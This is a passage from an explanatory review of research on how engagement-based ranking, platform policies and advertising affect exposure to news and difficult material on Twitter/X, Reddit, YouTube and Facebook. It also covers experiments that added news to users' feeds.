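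Overall, people said they liked the ranked posts slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so for political posts at least, the ranking was better at getting people to engage than at giving them what they said they wanted.

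Ranking by those stated preferences would have had mixed results. Milli and colleagues picked the ten posts each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that person had rated. These selections were less angry and less partisan, mainly because they contained fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side was about as common as before. A feed built this way could shield people from criticism of their own side while still showing them criticism of the other.

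Many posts tied because people could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent". When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility towards the other side, hostile posts became much rarer and readers didn't see more from their own side. The researchers had only 20 posts to choose from, about half of them selected for engagement, so the audit can't show how this tie-breaking would work across a whole platform.

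The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. But the main results held when GPT-4 judged the posts in place of the participants, so they don't depend entirely on the participants' own judgments.

A feed can show more angry posts without showing more news about the things that make people angry. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking demoted posts by traditional media in 2023. Their analysis covered more than 260,000 posts, according to Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics Right?* Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at QUT in Australia, reports that the ranking also promoted political activists. A newspaper's report on a famine may therefore have lost space to activists arguing about who was to blame. This could be partly because the ranked feed includes posts from accounts people don't follow, which leaves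 less room for the newspapers they do follow.

### Credible news on Reddit

Ranking by engagement can also affect people differently depending on what they already read. In *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, Moehring (2023) studied the largest politics community on Reddit, where people share and discuss news articles. Moehring used Reddit's published code to reconstruct each post's ranking score and look at moments when one post narrowly overtook another. Posts with nearly equal scores should be similarly interesting, so a sudden difference in comments shows the effect of position. Moving from second place to first raised the number of comments by 43.6%.

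Moehring used these estimates to model a feed that ranked articles by how likely each user was to comment. In the model, people who usually commented on articles from credible publishers continued to do so, while those who usually commented on articles from less credible publishers saw and commented on even more articles from those publishers. The model also predicted a narrower political range of publishers for each user.

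Promoting credible news would have reduced commenting modestly, according to predictions for a feed that Reddit didn't run. Ranking purely to increase comments on credible publishers' articles would have reduced total comments by 5.0%. A compromise would have raised those publishers' share of the average user's comments by 6.8 percentage points and reduced the total by only 2.0%. These figures count only comments, so they don't show whether people read articles without commenting.

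### Old audits and new feeds

Platforms change their rankings often enough that many audits describe systems that no longer exist. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 and said this cut viewing of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50–70%. Earlier audits had found paths from ordinary videos to far-right ones. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' later results differ, but nobody can rebuild the old system to check how much of the difference is due to the change. Their experiments date from early 2023 and cover only desktop computers.

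The Twitter audit took place shortly before the company first published its ranking code in March 2023. In April 2023, the ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, far fewer than the code X published in 2026. The audit's numbers therefore don't measure today's feed. But the Stanford-led study of X reported in 2026 also found that the feed treats outrage as interest, so the general pattern may have persisted.

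*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examined three changes to Facebook's feed that favoured personal and conversational posts over those from publishers and civic groups. One had an "immediate, massive, and sustained" effect on the share of political posts in the feed, although the number of political posts barely changed. News also became less visible, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). Meta promised in 2025 to show more news, so these findings may already be out of date.

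### Which kinds of difficult information did the audits measure?

Most attention has gone to material that users disagree with, but the results depend on what the feed is compared with. Twitter's ranked feed was more partisan than a chronological one, while YouTube's recommendations were less partisan than what committed viewers chose for themselves. On TikTok, accounts that favored one side of American politics were shown mostly that side. These audits measured political leaning or hostility, but not whether a post contained a good argument. For a rent cap campaigner, evidence against the cap and an insult aimed at tenants would both count as material from the other side, though the campaigner has much more reason to read the evidence.

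The audits offer only indirect evidence about distressing material, because most of them measured emotional tone. The Shorts audit would probably label a calm, factual report on a famine as neutral, and the audit of ordinary YouTube would count a furious review of a computer game as angry. Milli and colleagues came closer by asking people how posts made them feel, though a post can make someone sad because their football team lost. They found that Twitter's ranking made its feed somewhat sadder in 2023, but we don't know whether it showed people more or less of the suffering they had reason to know about.

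None of these audits measured how demanding the material was. The weak response to interest in the South China Sea might reflect a bias against complicated subjects or a shortage of clips on the topic. Researchers could start with existing data by scoring the transcripts for reading difficulty and checking whether recommendations get simpler, but this would miss demanding subjects described in simple words.

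The audits also don't cover information that implicates readers in harm, such as research on second-hand smoke shown to a smoker. Sock puppets are poorly suited to studying this because they have no real habits, purchases or children for the information to be about. The nearest evidence is that ranking posts by people's stated preferences would have removed some of the hostility towards their own political side, but such hostility is very different from evidence that a reader's own behaviour is harmful. To study the smoking example directly, researchers would need to ask people about their habits, collect their feeds and check whether smokers see less of this research than non-smokers who follow similar accounts.

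## What besides engagement ranking keeps hard subjects out of feeds?

A user who never sees a famine report can't tell why. The ranking system may have predicted that they would skip it, or the platform may limit posts of that kind. The newspaper that ran it may have stopped posting there. Or no newspaper may have commissioned the report because it wouldn't have paid for itself, in which case changing the ranking wouldn't help.

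Facebook deliberately limited political content between 2021 and 2025, and the case is well documented. It did so by relying less on engagement to rank posts, which is hard to reconcile with blaming engagement ranking for keeping hard subjects out of feeds.

### How Facebook turned politics down

Two product directors announced Facebook's policy on political content in February 2021, and the company updated the page for the next four years. Stepanov and Gupta (2021), in *Political Content in Feeds*, said users didn't want politics to "take over their News Feed". The company estimated that politics made up only about 3% of what people in the United States saw on Facebook. The first tests covered a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, then in the United States. They exempted government agencies and official health advice about COVID-19.

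By August 2021, Facebook was giving less weight to how likely a user was to comment on or share a political post, and more weight to how likely they were to respond negatively to posts about politics or current events. In July 2022 it reduced the weight on comments and shares worldwide, after finding this "an effective way to reduce the amount of political content".

This worked because comments and shares had been raising political posts in the ranking. Suppose a political post gets 0.3 points for expected comments and shares and 0.2 for everything else, while a recipe gets 0.1 and 0.3. The political post ranks higher, with 0.5 points to the recipe's 0.4. If the platform halves the points for expected comments and shares on political posts only, the political post drops to 0.35 and ranks below the recipe.

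A famine report that few people comment on would lose little reach from that change. It could lose more from the extra weight on negative reactions, if many users hide posts that upset them. Facebook warned publishers that the changes would affect public affairs content in general and might reduce their traffic. Meta's *Our approach to political content* also defines politics broadly, covering posts "potentially related to things such as laws, elections or social topics", which could easily include a famine report that mentions cuts to food aid.

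In 2023, Facebook said it was relying even less on engagement and more on surveys asking people what they found informative or worth their time. It also took steps to avoid showing several political posts in a row. In 2024, Instagram announced that it and Threads, another Meta app, would stop recommending political posts from accounts a user didn't follow, unless the user changed a setting.

Meta reversed course in January 2025 and began treating political content more like other content. Facebook kept the setting it had introduced in September 2024 that let users choose to see more political content, but by May 2025 the company was describing it as a way to see less.

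### How much did people stop seeing?

Meta didn't announce how much the policy reduced the reach of political posts, so researchers had to estimate it. Giglietto (2026), in *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, used Meta's research database to study about 2.5 million posts by Italian politicians and fringe political pages. The database records how often a post appeared on a screen for at least a quarter of a second, which is a much closer measure of exposure than a count of likes.

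Giglietto used statistical methods to find when views changed abruptly, without assuming that Meta's announcements gave the right dates. For members of parliament who held their seats throughout, average views per post changed as follows:

| Period | Average views per post |
|---|---|
| January to September 2021 | 53,368 |
| September 2021 to December 2022 | 26,079 |
| January 2023 to March 2025 | 14,869 |
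| March to November 2025 | 34,918 |

The first fall came about ten months before Meta said it had applied the policy worldwide, so Italy was probably part of the earlier tests. Views then recovered to only 65% of their original level. The second fall is harder to attribute to Meta, because it followed an Italian general election and interest in politics may have faded. The study also had no comparison group of non-political pages, so it can't rule out that changes affecting everyone on Facebook caused the falls.

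The policy may have helped some of the pages Meta had least reason to help. Giglietto also followed 146 pages that mostly attacked institutions, the mainstream media and COVID-19 vaccines. Their views per post fell by 24% between the first period and the third, but they posted about 60% more often, and their total weekly views rose from 43.4 million to 49.3 million. The re-elected politicians' total fell by 80%. A page that recycles grievances can post more often more easily than a member of parliament, who has a limited amount to announce each week.

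The best estimate for news comes from the United States, where *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* followed 40 national news organisations and found that the average number of reactions to their posts, such as likes, fell by about 78%. Reactions to 21 non-news pages, including those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League, rose by about as much. The news organisations posted roughly as often as before, and visits to a subset of their websites held fairly steady, so changes in the supply of news or in people's general interest in it are unlikely to explain the fall.

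Reactions are only a proxy for exposure, and people are often reluctant to "like" grim news. They were presumably just as reluctant in 2021, though, so that reluctance can't easily explain a 78% fall. A bigger limitation here is that the study counted all of an outlet's posts together, so it can't show whether a famine report lost more of its audience than a football result.

Reactions to news nearly doubled around the time Meta ended the policy, from 633 to 1,193 per post. However, the increase occurred only at outlets that independent raters considered low or medium in quality. The data end in February 2025, weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the policy from that of the political news.

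The evidence for Instagram is much weaker. Accountable Tech, a campaign group, reported in 2024 that several prominent accounts had lost an average of 65% of their reach in under three months. According to Tech Policy Press, the figure came from six accounts, and Meta said the decline could partly be "due to other factors". Meta's explanation is hard to rule out with so few accounts and no comparison group.

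The survey evidence on Meta's reversal is suggestive at best. Reported use of Facebook for news rose in 2026, and the Reuters Institute thinks Meta's decision may be part of the reason. The rise was concentrated among people aged 45 and over, with no significant increase among those aged 18 to 24, so the reversal doesn't seem to have brought much news to young adults who weren't already getting it on Facebook.

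Comparing what people follow with what they see can overstate how much ranking suppresses political posts. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* looked at the public pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed and found that about 18% of the posts were political, six times the 3% that Facebook reported for what people saw. But posts from followed sources made up only 30–40% of what people saw in 2021 and 2022. If nothing else in the feed was political, 18% of that share would be 5–7% of the whole feed. The remaining gap could be due to ranking, or to the researchers and Facebook defining politics differently.

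### When the news stops arriving

In August 2023, Meta blocked all news on Facebook and Instagram for Canadian users in response to the Online News Act, a new law that required large platforms to negotiate payments to news organisations. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) reports that engagement then fell by about 64% on the Facebook pages of national news outlets and by about 85% on those of local outlets.

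Nearly half of the local outlets stopped posting within four months. Even if Meta lifted the block, a reader in a small town might see no local news until the town's newspaper started posting on Facebook again. An auditor who studied that reader's feed without knowing about the law could easily conclude that the ranking demoted local news.

Some Canadians got around the block by posting screenshots of articles in political groups. The screenshots were less common than news links had been, but they attracted similar levels of engagement. So at least some people were still interested in the news after it disappeared from their feeds.

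### Why hard subjects can earn less

Advertising can reduce the supply of difficult material before any feed ranks it. Many companies don't want their adverts to appear beside upsetting stories, so they use blocklists to keep them off pages containing certain words. A list might include "killed", "rape" or "suicide". When many advertisers block the same word, fewer compete for the space beside an article that uses it, which tends to lower the price the publisher can charge.

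Suppose a news site earns £8 per 1,000 views from an ordinary article but only £3 from one about a war. If each costs £400 to produce and gets 100,000 views, the ordinary article makes £400 in profit and the war article loses £100. An editor who had to cut costs would have a reason to cover the war less, even if readers were equally interested in both articles and ranking played no part in the decision.

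Blocklists are also crude. One that contains "suicide" applies equally to an article about how to help a suicidal friend and a lurid account of a celebrity's death. A newspaper can sometimes replace a listed word, but it would struggle to cover a famine for long without mentioning death.

YouTube shares advertising revenue with many of the people who make its videos, but it limits or removes adverts on material that advertisers are likely to object to. Sensitive subjects include war, abuse and suicide. How much a video can earn depends partly on how graphic it is and whether it has an educational or journalistic purpose, so creators have to guess which videos will lose adverts. Even a video that does well in the recommendations can earn its maker very little.

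Many creators respond by using coded words, such as "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide" and "grape" for "rape". Some are trying to protect their income, and others think the platform will otherwise remove the video or show it to fewer people. They often can't check whether the ordinary word would have caused these problems, so the habit can spread because of a rumour.

Coded words keep a subject in the feed but make it harder to find, filter and count. Someone searching for help after an assault may not know the current code. A user who has muted the word "suicide" after a death in the family may still get videos about people who "unalived" themselves. Researchers who count posts by searching for ordinary words will undercount them and may conclude that the subject is rarer than it is.

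Other creators drop the subject. That is harder to detect, because a video nobody made leaves no record in the platform's data.

### A recommender that learns from what people skip

*A Look Into News Avoidance Through AWRS* (Azevedo, Suzumura and Yasui, 2024) presents an avoidance-aware recommender system. AWRS uses the articles that most people ignore to predict more accurately what each reader will click on, not to spare readers bad news.

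The system defines an article's avoidance as the share of its showings that didn't lead to a click:

avoidance = 1 − (clicks ÷ times shown)

An article that readers saw 50 times and clicked on 20 times has an avoidance of 0.6. The system also calculates how widely the site has shown the article, and uses the two figures to place it in a square on a five-by-five grid. It learns what each square implies about the people who click on articles in it, and combines this with the article's text and age and the reader's past clicks.

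The idea behind it is that clicks on unpopular articles reveal more about a reader's interests. Someone who reads about the Oscars may only be following the crowd, but someone who reads a chess article that nearly everyone else ignored probably likes chess.

Azevedo and colleagues tested AWRS against 11 other systems on old click records from English, Norwegian and Japanese news services. The table shows roughly how often each system scored an article that a reader had clicked on above one they hadn't. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

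| Language | AWRS | Best of the other systems |
|---|---|---|
| English | 63.7% | 62.2% |
| Norwegian | 81.2% | 72.8% |
| Japanese | 65.8% | 55.7% |

The Japanese result is the most convincing. The English improvement is small, and the Norwegian one depends on the size of the grid. With seven rows and columns instead of five, AWRS scored 65.6% on the Norwegian data, worse than the best competing method. No readers received the recommendations, so the tests can't show how AWRS would change what people read.

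The formula is a poor measure of avoidance in the psychological sense. Azevedo and colleagues say that people may avoid an article out of disinterest, discomfort or distrust, but the formula doesn't distinguish between these reasons. A famine report and a dull parking notice could both score 0.96. AWRS might still help the famine report reach readers, because it treats a click on a widely ignored article as strong evidence of what that reader wants. For readers who don't click, AWRS is another system that learns from what they skip.

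### A filter people write for themselves

*Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscomfortFilter, a tool that lets people say what they want to avoid. The researchers first interviewed 15 people about recommendations that had made them uncomfortable. One had searched for adult products out of curiosity and then kept seeing them. Another watched horror videos during the day but hated getting them at night.

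Most platforms already have a "Not Interested" button, but 13 of the people interviewed said its options were too vague, 11 worried that it would permanently remove something they wanted to hide only for a while, and 12 disliked not knowing whether it had worked.

DiscomfortFilter is a browser extension that filters a platform's own recommendations. Whenever the user clicks on an item, a language model compares it with one the user saw at the same time and ignored, and suggests what made the difference. The tool combines many such comparisons into a ranked list of what the user seems to like. It shows the user a summary and asks what is wrong with it. The user can reply in ordinary language, and the tool turns the reply into a rule for the user to edit and approve. The model then checks each new recommendation against the rules and hides any that match. It also logs what it hides and why,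 so that the user can correct it.

For a week, twenty-four people on Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site, used a tool that let them write rules for hiding content. Zhihu had classified one woman as interested in conflicts between wives and their mothers-in-law because she had looked up a few related topics. She wrote a rule to hide the subject, saw in the log that the rule had also hidden part of a novel she was enjoying, and added an exception for fiction.

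On average, the tool checked 1,093 items per person during the week and hid 124. Each participant then judged ten randomly chosen hidden items and ten that the tool had let through. Participants agreed with its decision on 173 of the 240 hidden items, or 72%. At that rate, it wrongly hid about 35 items per person, and seven participants complained that it had applied their rules too broadly.

Liu and colleagues also report that the tool caught 84% of the items participants wanted hidden. That figure is probably much too high for ordinary use, because half the items participants judged were ones the tool had hidden, whereas it hid only about 11% of everything it checked. Participants said it should have hidden 32 of the 240 items it let through. If the same proportion holds for the 969 items it let through in an average person's week, the tool missed about 129 unwelcome items and correctly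 hid about 89, so it caught roughly 40% of them.

All the participants still preferred the tool to the "Not Interested" button. But the study measured whether they found it useful and easy to use, not whether it made them less distressed, and there was no comparison group. Most participants had university degrees and may have been unusually patient with a tool that needs so much instruction.

There is a case for such filters even if this one doesn't work well. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that badly timed recommendations, such as reminders of a relationship that has just ended, can cause anxiety and distress. These reminders don't make people better informed. Filters may also help when the material is worth knowing about, because a person who can switch off war footage at bedtime may be more willing to read about the war the next day.

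People can also see and control a filter they write themselves more easily than one that software infers from their behaviour. Skipping a post lowers the chance of seeing similar ones, but the user didn't ask for that, may not notice it and can't easily undo it. With DiscomfortFilter, the user can read the rule, see what it has hidden and switch it off. Meta's limit on political recommendations falls between the two. Instagram announced it and let people opt out, but it applied to everyone who never found the setting, including people who would have liked more politics.

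A filter that users set up themselves can also change what the platform recommends. In the Zhihu study, the share of items that matched a typical rule fell steadily over five days, which suggests that the platform was recommending fewer of them. Liu and colleagues think this happened because people couldn't click on hidden items, and Zhihu's software treated the lack of clicks as a loss of interest. Interest in some of the subjects may also have faded anyway. But if the explanation is right, someone who hides news of a war for a month and then deletes the rule could find that the platform has stopped recommending that news.

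## What happens when a feed is changed to show more serious news?

People whose feeds have stopped showing them news can try to get it back by watching some. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) automated this viewing for several hundred YouTube users to find out whether people watch little news because they don't want it or because YouTube rarely offers it. They call the second problem interest bias, a recommender's tendency to show even less news to people who have watched little of it.

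### Retraining YouTube

The researchers first tested this on 8,600 sock puppets, which replayed the viewing histories of 215 real Americans and then played some news videos. One news video raised the share of news in the recommendations to 1.27 times its earlier level, and nine roughly doubled it. When the sock puppets played half as many news videos as there were videos of any kind in the person's history, the share rose to 3.6 times its earlier level. The news videos came from 39 outlets that Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates news sources, had scored as reliable and not strongly partisan.

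The team then ran a month-long experiment with 2,142 American adults who used YouTube more than once a week. Participants installed a browser extension, which spent the first week simply recording what YouTube recommended and what they watched. In the second and third weeks, it did different things for three randomly assigned groups:

- For the first group, it played a news video every ten minutes in a hidden browser tab. Participants didn't see these videos, but YouTube added them to their history. Of every four, one came from a left-leaning channel, one from a right-leaning channel and two from centrist channels.
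- For the second group, it added a banner about the benefits of news, with a button that opened YouTube's news section.
- For the third group, it changed nothing.

Both changes are nudges because they alter how YouTube presents videos but leave every video available. In the fourth week, the extension went back to recording. The main analysis covers the 1,188 people who watched at least seven videos in the first three weeks, including at least one while the nudges were running.

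| Group | News recommended, week 1 | News recommended, weeks 2–3 | News watched, week 1 | News watched, weeks 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden news videos | 7.9% | 16.4% | 4.5% | 18.7% |
| Banner | 8.9% | 7.7% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| No change | 8.3% | 7.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% |

People in the first group watched about one more news video per day of use than people whose YouTube hadn't changed, after allowing for differences between the groups such as age and earlier viewing. The share of news in their viewing was about 16 percentage points higher. They didn't spend less time on YouTube, and they used it on slightly more days. The banner had no clear effect on what people watched.

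"News" here means any video from a list of 1,625 news channels, whatever its topic. A weather forecast counts as much as a report on a famine, so the experiment shows that people watched more news, but not whether they watched more difficult material.

The study by Yu and colleagues offers some evidence about exposure to material people disagree with. It scored the political slant of videos on a scale where zero is the centre and positive numbers are to the right. For very conservative participants, the average recommendation moved from 0.35 before the nudge to 0.24 afterwards, and the average video they watched moved from 0.59 to 0.46. Their recommendations became more balanced, but the videos they watched were still further right, on average, than those recommended. Fewer people were still active by the end, so the later figures are less reliable.

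### Interest bias or lack of interest?

When people got more news recommendations on YouTube, their news viewing rose at least as much as the recommendations did. People who watched little news only because they didn't care for it would have ignored the extra recommendations, so this rise is good evidence that YouTube had been offering some people less news than they were willing to watch.

Yu and colleagues also argue that recommendations drive viewing more than viewing drives recommendations. Each extra percentage point of news in one day's recommendations was followed by a rise of 0.16 points in news's share of the next day's viewing, while the reverse effect was only 0.02 points. This analysis is less convincing than the main comparison, because nobody randomised how much news YouTube recommended from one day to the next. The link is also too weak to explain the main result. At that rate,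 the 8.5-point rise in recommendations would add less than 1.5 points to viewing, which actually rose by 14. Most of the effect must have happened within the same day or in some way this model misses.

The participants already thought news was important before the experiment began, rating it 4.05 out of 5 on average, so the banner repeated something they believed. Only 12.7% of them clicked its button. The banner's failure suggests that reminding people of the benefits of news is a poor way to get them to watch it. It doesn't show what would happen if they became more interested, so users' own attitudes may still matter.

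People's viewing after the nudge ended suggests that interest does matter. In week 4, news still made up 19% of the first group's recommendations, but its share of their viewing fell from 18.7% to 8.7%. That was still about twice the level in week 1, so the effect hadn't disappeared. For most participants, week 4 fell at Christmas or New Year, which may fully explain the drop.

The experiment also couldn't distinguish people who had never thought about the news from people who were avoiding it. For the first group, a few hidden videos might correct a wrong guess by the software. People who had stopped watching news because it upset them would again see the videos they had been avoiding. Yu and colleagues thought this amount of exposure was unlikely to harm well-being, but they didn't measure whether it did.

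The researchers asked people about political participation, belief in true and false claims, hostility between the parties and support for democratic norms. Watching more news had no detectable effect on any of them. But for this part they compared people who had watched different amounts of news, not the groups they had created at random. People who choose to watch more news differ in other ways, which could hide a real effect or create a false one. The survey also came after only two weeks of the nudge, which the researchers say may have been too short.

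### Five new ranking rules

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test. From September 2024 to February 2025, around the American presidential election, they changed what volunteers saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. They held a competition for new ranking rules, chose three of the entries and added two of their own.

Each volunteer installed a Chrome extension on a computer. When they opened one of the sites, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the volunteer saw them. The server also received the comparison group's posts but returned them unchanged, so a slower page can't explain the results. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the analysis covers the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey.

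The main outcome was affective polarisation, or how much more people like their own party than the other one. Participants rated their warmth towards each party's supporters from 0 to 100 and said how comfortable they were having friends from each party. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors. If the margin is larger than the effect, the result is compatible with no change.

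| Ranking rule | Affective polarisation | User experience | News knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move constructive posts up | −0.015 ± 0.037 | −0.025 ± 0.037 | +0.041 ± 0.131 |
| Move constructive posts up and toxic posts down | −0.042 ± 0.033 | −0.016 ± 0.037 | −0.028 ± 0.129 |
| Replace political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 ± 0.037 | −0.064 ± 0.033 | −0.019 ± 0.129 |
| Replace political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 ± 0.035 | −0.010 ± 0.035 | −0.019 ± 0.131 |
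| Add news | −0.044 ± 0.033 | −0.068 ± 0.035 | −0.089 ± 0.129 |
| All five combined | −0.027 ± 0.024 | −0.038 ± 0.024 | −0.024 ± 0.090 |

The last row is the fairest test of the project because the researchers had announced in advance that they would combine the five rules. Together, the rules reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. On average, people rated their own party about 40 points warmer than the other, and this gap narrowed by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-term rise in the United States of 0.6 points a year, so the narrowing equals about two and a half years of that rise. The comparison is a bit generous, since the 1.5-point change was not statistically significant by the usual standard, although the change in the combined index was.

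Users reported worse experiences on an index covering whether they had recently made a meaningful connection on each site, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. Their well-being, empathy for the other party and support for political violence did not clearly change.

People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Across all three platforms, average daily use fell by about 0.19 minutes from around eight and a half, which could be chance. The increase on X disappeared when the researchers excluded people who had been using X for more than five minutes a week, so the increase seems to have come from regular users. The researchers say they don't know why X differed.

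### What adding news did

Only one of the five rules, Add News, was a direct attempt to show people more serious news. It drew on 95 news sources that two rating organisations considered reliable, with a quarter of the posts from the left, half from the centre and a quarter from the right. Added posts could make up no more than 15% of what a person saw in a day. The software chose news that resembled posts already in each user's feed. The researchers assigned 1,444 people to this rule.

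Affective polarisation fell by 0.044 standard deviations under Add News (plausible range 0.011 to 0.077). This was the largest fall of any rule, but the experiment was too small to show that Add News did better than the other four. With five rules and eight survey outcomes, a couple of results would probably pass the usual test for statistical significance by chance.

The decline in user experience, 0.068 standard deviations with a plausible range of 0.033 to 0.103, is harder to attribute to chance. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news may have upset people, or that the new posts may have replaced ones they valued. The second explanation fits the party-stereotype rule, which replaced posts, but Add News didn't remove anything. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's summary of the results, adds that more news about the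 other party may be "just kind of a downer", and that the team hadn't had time to refine the rules with users.

The index makes this result difficult to judge. A good report on a famine should affect people negatively, and many would say that what it describes is bad for the world. Two of the four questions therefore lower a feed's score for showing distressing material, even when people have reason to know about it. Add News could have taught people something useful and still scored worse overall because of their answers to those two questions. The combined score can't show whether this happened.

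There is other evidence that news can be upsetting. *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (2026) compared people who had started to see a social media news feed with similar people who hadn't. The first group's expressions of depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose sharply, then eased over the following weeks. They also posted and commented more. But the study didn't assign people to the feed at random, and some may have turned to it because something bad was happening. Someone discussing a famine can also use sad words without being depressed. Add News, which did assign people at random, had no clear effect on well-being.

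### Did anyone learn more?

These experiments offer fair support for the idea that platforms can show more serious news without people using them much less. The YouTube nudge didn't reduce use, and Add News had almost no effect on total time across the three sites, although people spent about 7% less time on Facebook. Neither experiment measured advertising revenue, which could fall even if people stayed just as long, because many advertisers avoid distressing stories.

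There is much less evidence that the added news made people better informed. In the surveys, Stray and colleagues showed participants five recent political headlines, some altered to be false, and asked which events had really happened. For example, participants saw a true headline that the US economy had added far fewer jobs than expected in July and a false one that a federal court had ruled that Google was not an illegal monopoly. People whose feeds contained added news scored slightly lower than the comparison group (by 0.089 standard deviations), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The plausible range runs from a loss of 0.22 to a gain of 0.04, so a large improvement on this quiz is unlikely.

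One possible reason is that participants saw little added news. If they divided their time evenly between posts, it took up at most about 75 seconds of an average day. On Facebook, the added news didn't start until 21 October, and the software that collected new posts there stopped working for a while around the week of the pre-election survey. But there was still enough added news to worsen people's reports of their experience.

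The experiment also covered only computers. More than half of the participants said they spent over 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension could change their feeds only during the few minutes they spent on three sites in one browser. The rest of their feeds, mostly on phones, stayed the same. The Challenge team expects larger effects if a platform adopts rules like these everywhere, partly because journalists and politicians would adapt what they post. That is plausible, but the same reasoning suggests that people's experience could also worsen more. Some team members are now building customised feeds for users of Bluesky, a smaller social network, which may provide a test.

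The quiz consisted of headlines, so noticing the right one in a feed would have been enough to answer correctly. Failing to read the articles would explain the result better if the quiz had asked about details, such as why a court had ruled as it did. People would have had to scroll past the relevant headlines without taking them in, or never have seen them.

The second of these is quite likely, because Add News chose stories that resembled what each person already saw. Someone whose feed was full of football may have got football news from a reliable newspaper, which wouldn't help with a question about the Supreme Court. The questions also came from the top stories on Google News during an election, and many participants would have heard about those from television or friends. The added news might have had more effect on a quiz about less prominent subjects, such as a distant famine or the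 details of a pension reform.

People can learn from news on social media when they follow news accounts. In *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025) asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks with notifications switched on. One group followed news organisations, and the other followed accounts about cooking, cinema or art. The news group ended up knowing more about current affairs. According to UC Davis' *Mainstream News in Your Feed Sharpens Fact-Checking Skills*, they also became better at telling true stories from false ones and didn't spend less time on the platforms.

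So two weeks can be long enough for people to learn something. But these participants knew they were following the news, and each notification gave them another reason to look at it. People with altered feeds had agreed only to small changes in what they saw. The difference between the two results may come from the notifications, the deliberate choice to follow the news, or the quiz questions. No experiment has yet varied these one at a time.

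The position of the added posts may matter too. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated version of X with 13,835 artificial users, each a language model with an assigned age, gender and level of education. Adding two news posts at random places in a feed of 40 led to 0.23 likes, comments, reposts or follows per feed. Adding four led to 0.36. Putting two posts in the first and third places led to 1.62, so position mattered far more than the number of posts in this simulation.

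Li and colleagues checked the simulation against the YouTube experiment. Using the experiment's public data, they calculated that the nudge had increased the share of news in recommendations by about 12 percentage points, a little more than the difference between the simple averages, and the share in viewing by about 16. News's share of viewing rose by 1.36 points for each point its share of recommendations rose. In the simulation, the equivalent figures for engagement were 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four.

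The match gives some support to the simulated effect of adding posts, but not to the simulated effect of moving them to the top. The artificial users are language models that read the whole feed as one long text, and these models often give too much weight to the beginning of a long text. When the researchers added no news, 70% of the artificial users' engagement went to the first three posts. Real people also favour the top of a list, but probably not as strongly. An increase in likes also would not show that people had learned anything.

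Much of the evidence for adding news comes from overlapping teams. Magdalena Wojcieszak, a communication researcher at UC Davis, worked on the YouTube experiment, Add News, the study of Instagram and WhatsApp, and the simulation. Because the results are mixed, there's little reason to suspect these teams of reporting only successes, but it would be useful for other researchers to repeat the work.

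### Ranking by what people say they want

Add News gave people posts that the researchers thought worthwhile. A platform could instead ask users what they want and rank posts by their answers, which is called ranking by stated preference. Since nobody can rate every post, the platform would survey people about a small sample and train software to predict their answers about the rest. It could then add each post's predicted answer to its engagement score.

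Asking users what they want to see can change a feed's ranking only if the platform gives their answers enough weight. In the earlier example of a simple ranking formula, a famine report scored 0.38 on engagement and a comedy clip scored 0.70. Suppose the software predicts that 60% of users would say they want posts like the report and 30% would say they want posts like the clip. If the platform adds these figures to the engagement scores, the report gets 0.98 and the clip gets 1.00, so the clip still ranks higher. If the platform doubles the weight of the survey answers, the report gets 1.58 and the clip gets 1.30, so the report ranks higher.

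Users can also describe in general terms what they want to see. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people choose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect and reordered the posts to match. The new order had no correlation with the order produced by engagement. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), software built feeds from interviews with users. Participants preferred these feeds 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. When people set up a feed through a structured form instead, they liked it about as much as the baseline. People may find it hard to describe what they want without follow-up questions.

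People seem to watch the content they ask for when a feed shows it to them. *Compass* (2026) describes a field study of a system that let users list what they wanted to see more of and what they wanted to avoid. Its feeds contained more of the content users had asked for, and users spent a larger share of their viewing time on that content than the comparison group did. But people can ask for gardening videos as well as news about a famine, so these results don't show that stated preferences favour difficult material.

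*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) comes closer to that question, though it had only 20 participants, all Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants first had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins between eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from reliable sources but didn't engage with them any more than with posts from unreliable ones.

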